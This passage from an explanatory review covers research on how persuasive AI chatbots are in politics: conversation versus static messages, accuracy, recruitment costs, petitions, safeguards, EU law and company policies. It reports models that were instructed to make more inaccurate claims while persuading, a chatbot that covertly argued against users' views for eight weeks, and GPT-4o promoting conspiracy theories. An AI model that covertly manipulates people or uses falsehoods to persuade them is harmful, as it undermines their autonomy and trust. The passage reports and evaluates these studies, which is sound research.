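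The 2026 results also complicate the earlier calculations based on claims. Hackenburg and colleagues plotted persuasion against the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where going from two claims to four covers the same distance as going from 12 to 24. If the first few claims matter most, a message with one or two could be much less persuasive than a conversation with three or four. The fixed rate of 0.30pp per claim would then understate how much of GPT-4o's conversation advantage comes from information. Counting the claims in the static messages would help to settle this.

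### The cost in accuracy

Instructing a model to supply more facts also makes a larger share of them wrong. In the 2025 study, the instruction to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 82 to 72 percent for GPT-4.5 in Study 3. A claim counted as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100. The reward model that made the Llama models more persuasive also lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

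Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined all the methods that worked. They trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, instruction, post-training and personalization would persuade most, and looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The persuasive effect in these conversations was 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 on average. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in an average conversation.

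The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of the methods that increased persuasion, not the reason those methods worked. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.73 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This was a weak test because the rise in inaccurate claims was so small. But in the wider data, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were less persuasive.

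Participants were poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Someone who pushes a model to make as many claims as possible therefore gains no persuasive advantage from false claims over true ones, but loses little by leaving the false ones in.

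## Does the advantage matter outside surveys, and what follows for policy?

Paid survey participants have already agreed to talk to the chatbot. Outside surveys, a chatbot's influence depends on how many people talk to it as well as how much it persuades them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) suggest that getting people to engage may be the "primary bottleneck" in using AI to change behaviour.

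The average shift in a population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on each of them. Suppose 30 percent of the voters a campaign contacts read a static message, while 2 percent accept a conversation (these figures are invented). If the message moves its readers by 6.9pp, as GPT-4.5's did in the UK study, average opinion among the contacted voters shifts by about 2.1pp. If the conversation moves people by 10.5pp, the average shifts by only 0.2pp. With those effects, conversation does better only if it reaches more than about two-thirds as many people as the message. With the effects that remained after a month in Study 1, it would need to reach about 95 percent as many.

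### The cost of starting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people for political conversations with advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. One advertisement offered $1 for talking with the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9 percent) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot. If both formats had kept their UK survey effects, a static message would have moved average opinion more than the chatbot if over about 1.4 percent of those people had read it.

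The researchers then estimated the cost of persuading one person by each method. The effects in the table are lasting changes in the share of people who support a policy, not points on an agreement scale.

| Route | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
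| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements keep 1 percent of their survey effect in the real world, while conversations keep all of it. The 1 percent figure was the lowest answer from 12 academics and campaign practitioners they had asked about advertisements; the median was 14 percent. They used the lowest answer because real campaigns usually achieve little and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, the YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbot routes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, since Prolific participants were more willing to engage with it than people who came from Meta.

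Conversation was also hard to scale up. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Chen and colleagues call these people "votes", but their experiments measured support for policies, not how people voted.

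### Conversation against campaign advertisements

The same project compared chatbots with videos in two survey experiments. In the first, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points. About 5 points of each effect remained after five weeks. The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the advertisements, and slightly worse when the researchers used the full five-point answer scale.

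Newer models did better. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le tested four chatbots on 12,988 people (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advertisement, but the researchers took the advertisement's figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it to match the new sample.

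Better models may not explain the whole improvement. The chatbots in the newer study typically wrote 614 words per conversation, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. The two projects' results show that a conversation can now persuade people who take part in it more than a short campaign video can. But neither project included a static text by the same model, so the results don't show how much of that advantage comes from the exchange itself.

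### Everyday chatbots and campaign texts

Most people already use a chatbot for other things, so someone who controlled a popular one could try to persuade its users without advertising to start a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's prior view without revealing its aim. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

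The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

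Both treatments were conversations, so the experiment does not test conversation against static text. It also does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The stealth chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, so people who rarely discussed economic policy would have seen few of its arguments. The open conversation focused on the policy and came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The result does show that a chatbot's ability to reply is not enough to make it persuasive. The large effects in surveys seem to depend on people paying attention to an argument about one issue for several minutes.

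In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns sought that attention by text message. Their chatbots worked from campaign-approved material and could hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The chatbots recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business called the technology revolutionary, while others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI would not improve. An automated text is a cheap way to invite a voter to talk, but a voter who never replies has only read a static message.

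Voters may also dislike campaign outreach by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. In both countries, people found AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They were also more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. AI did worse on five measures, but willingness to take part in the conversation was not one of them, so it is unclear how much this dislike would reduce the number of people who talk to a campaign's chatbot.

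### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign a petition. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models try to persuade 14,779 British adults to support one of eight real causes, including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organization.

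The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Signing a petition is easy, and the participants were being paid for their time, but signing still takes some effort. The effects were as large as or larger than many that other researchers have found for face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

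The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, though with so few data points, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected. The results for individual strategies are more informative. Supplying facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but was the least effective strategy for getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who already supported it.

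These experiments had no static message, so nobody knows whether conversation has an advantage in getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues list comparisons of conversation with static messages among the findings that may not carry over from attitudes to behaviour. A supporter of the cause who had never heard of the petition might sign it after seeing only a link.

### Better tests, but no election forecasts

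The conversation advantage gives developers a good reason to test persuasive models in conversation. A test that used only single messages would have missed about a third of GPT-4.5's effect. Earlier company tests had this gap. Chen and colleagues criticized OpenAI's 2024 assessment of its o1 model for relying mainly on how persuasive people thought its messages were, which rarely matches how much messages change minds. Anthropic's 2024 tests measured changes in opinion, but only after people had read a single argument.

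Developers would also need to test several ways of instructing a model. Leading with facts was the most persuasive instruction in the UK study. But when Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction to GPT-4.1 in 2025, its effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

The advantage does not support forecasts that chatbots will swing elections. Forecasters would need to estimate how many undecided voters will talk to the chatbots, how much of the effect will last until election day, and whether changing someone's mind about a policy will change their vote. They would also have to account for opposing campaigns using the same tools.

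Some evidence for concern comes from real elections. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes experiments in which AI models talked with voters before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland, with effects several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. The comparison is indirect, because the advertisement effects came from earlier experiments with different participants. Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that real-world influence may be harder to achieve than persuasion in a study.

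Private conversations leave little public trace, so a lack of evidence is less reassuring here than it would be for television advertising. Small effects could also matter if a company or government altered a chatbot that most voters used. By Kalla's estimates, covertly moving every voter by 1 point would shift average opinion about as much as having an open conversation with one voter in 21. Few campaigns could control a very popular chatbot and avoid discovery for the eight weeks the covert approach would require. The concern is therefore more serious about the companies that run chatbots, and anyone able to direct them, than about a campaign that has to recruit its own audience.

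### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Requiring accuracy can greatly weaken persuasion that depends on falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o talked with people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, arguing either for it or against it. With its normal safeguards, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

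In conversations promoting conspiracies, the instruction cut the share of clearly false claims from 23 to 6 percent. It would probably do less to limit persuasion on ordinary policy questions, where both sides can find true facts to cite. In the UK study, the conversations' persuasiveness did not come from false claims. Anyone who writes their own instructions for a model can also leave this one out, unless the developer builds it in. Costello and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

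Warning listeners that a chatbot is politically biased can make it less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, some of them read that its training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. This warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40 percent), and a milder one reduced it by 23 percent.

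People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, which fits Tomaino's suggestion that AI persuades partly because people don't bother to argue with it. But the chatbot was correcting mistakes, so the warning left people less well informed. Politicians could use similar warnings to discredit any chatbot that contradicts them.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI seems to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was equally persuasive in conversations about immigration whether it identified itself as a human or as an AI. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that labels didn't make static messages less persuasive either, based on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans.

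Telling people that the AI is meant to persuade them may work better, but the evidence conflicts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found in an experiment with 1,500 people that this disclosure reduced persuasion. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar disclosure did not detectably weaken an AI's effect on belief in conspiracy theories, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest reduction. The topics may explain the difference, since people might resist a political campaign more than a correction backed by evidence.

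### Laws and company rules

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It does not ban persuasion as such, so a chatbot that openly argues for a policy with accurate facts would probably be legal. A chatbot that hides its purpose and invents evidence might be illegal, but a regulator would still have to show that significant harm was likely.

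The Act also classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, which would probably include a chatbot that texts voters for a campaign. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until as late as December 2027. Under a separate rule, chatbots must tell people that they are talking with an AI unless this is obvious. Judging by the labelling experiments, this rule may help people decide whether to talk, but it is unlikely to make the conversation less persuasive.

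The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing the UK finding. It calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation", and specifically mentions multi-turn interactions. The EU's rules on political advertising, which took full effect in October 2025, require advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. These rules cover political messages spread by any means, so they probably apply to a campaign's chatbot, but they would not normally apply to a general-purpose chatbot that answers a user's political question without acting on anyone's behalf.

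Google DeepMind's framework addresses conversation more directly than those of other companies. In September 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of their interactions. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would address the problem through its rules for how models behave and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in its versions up to the end of 2025, although the company's usage policy prohibited deceptive political content and the targeting of voters. These usage rules apply to both conversations and static messages, but they depend on the company detecting misuse and don't require it to measure how persuasive a model is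 before release.
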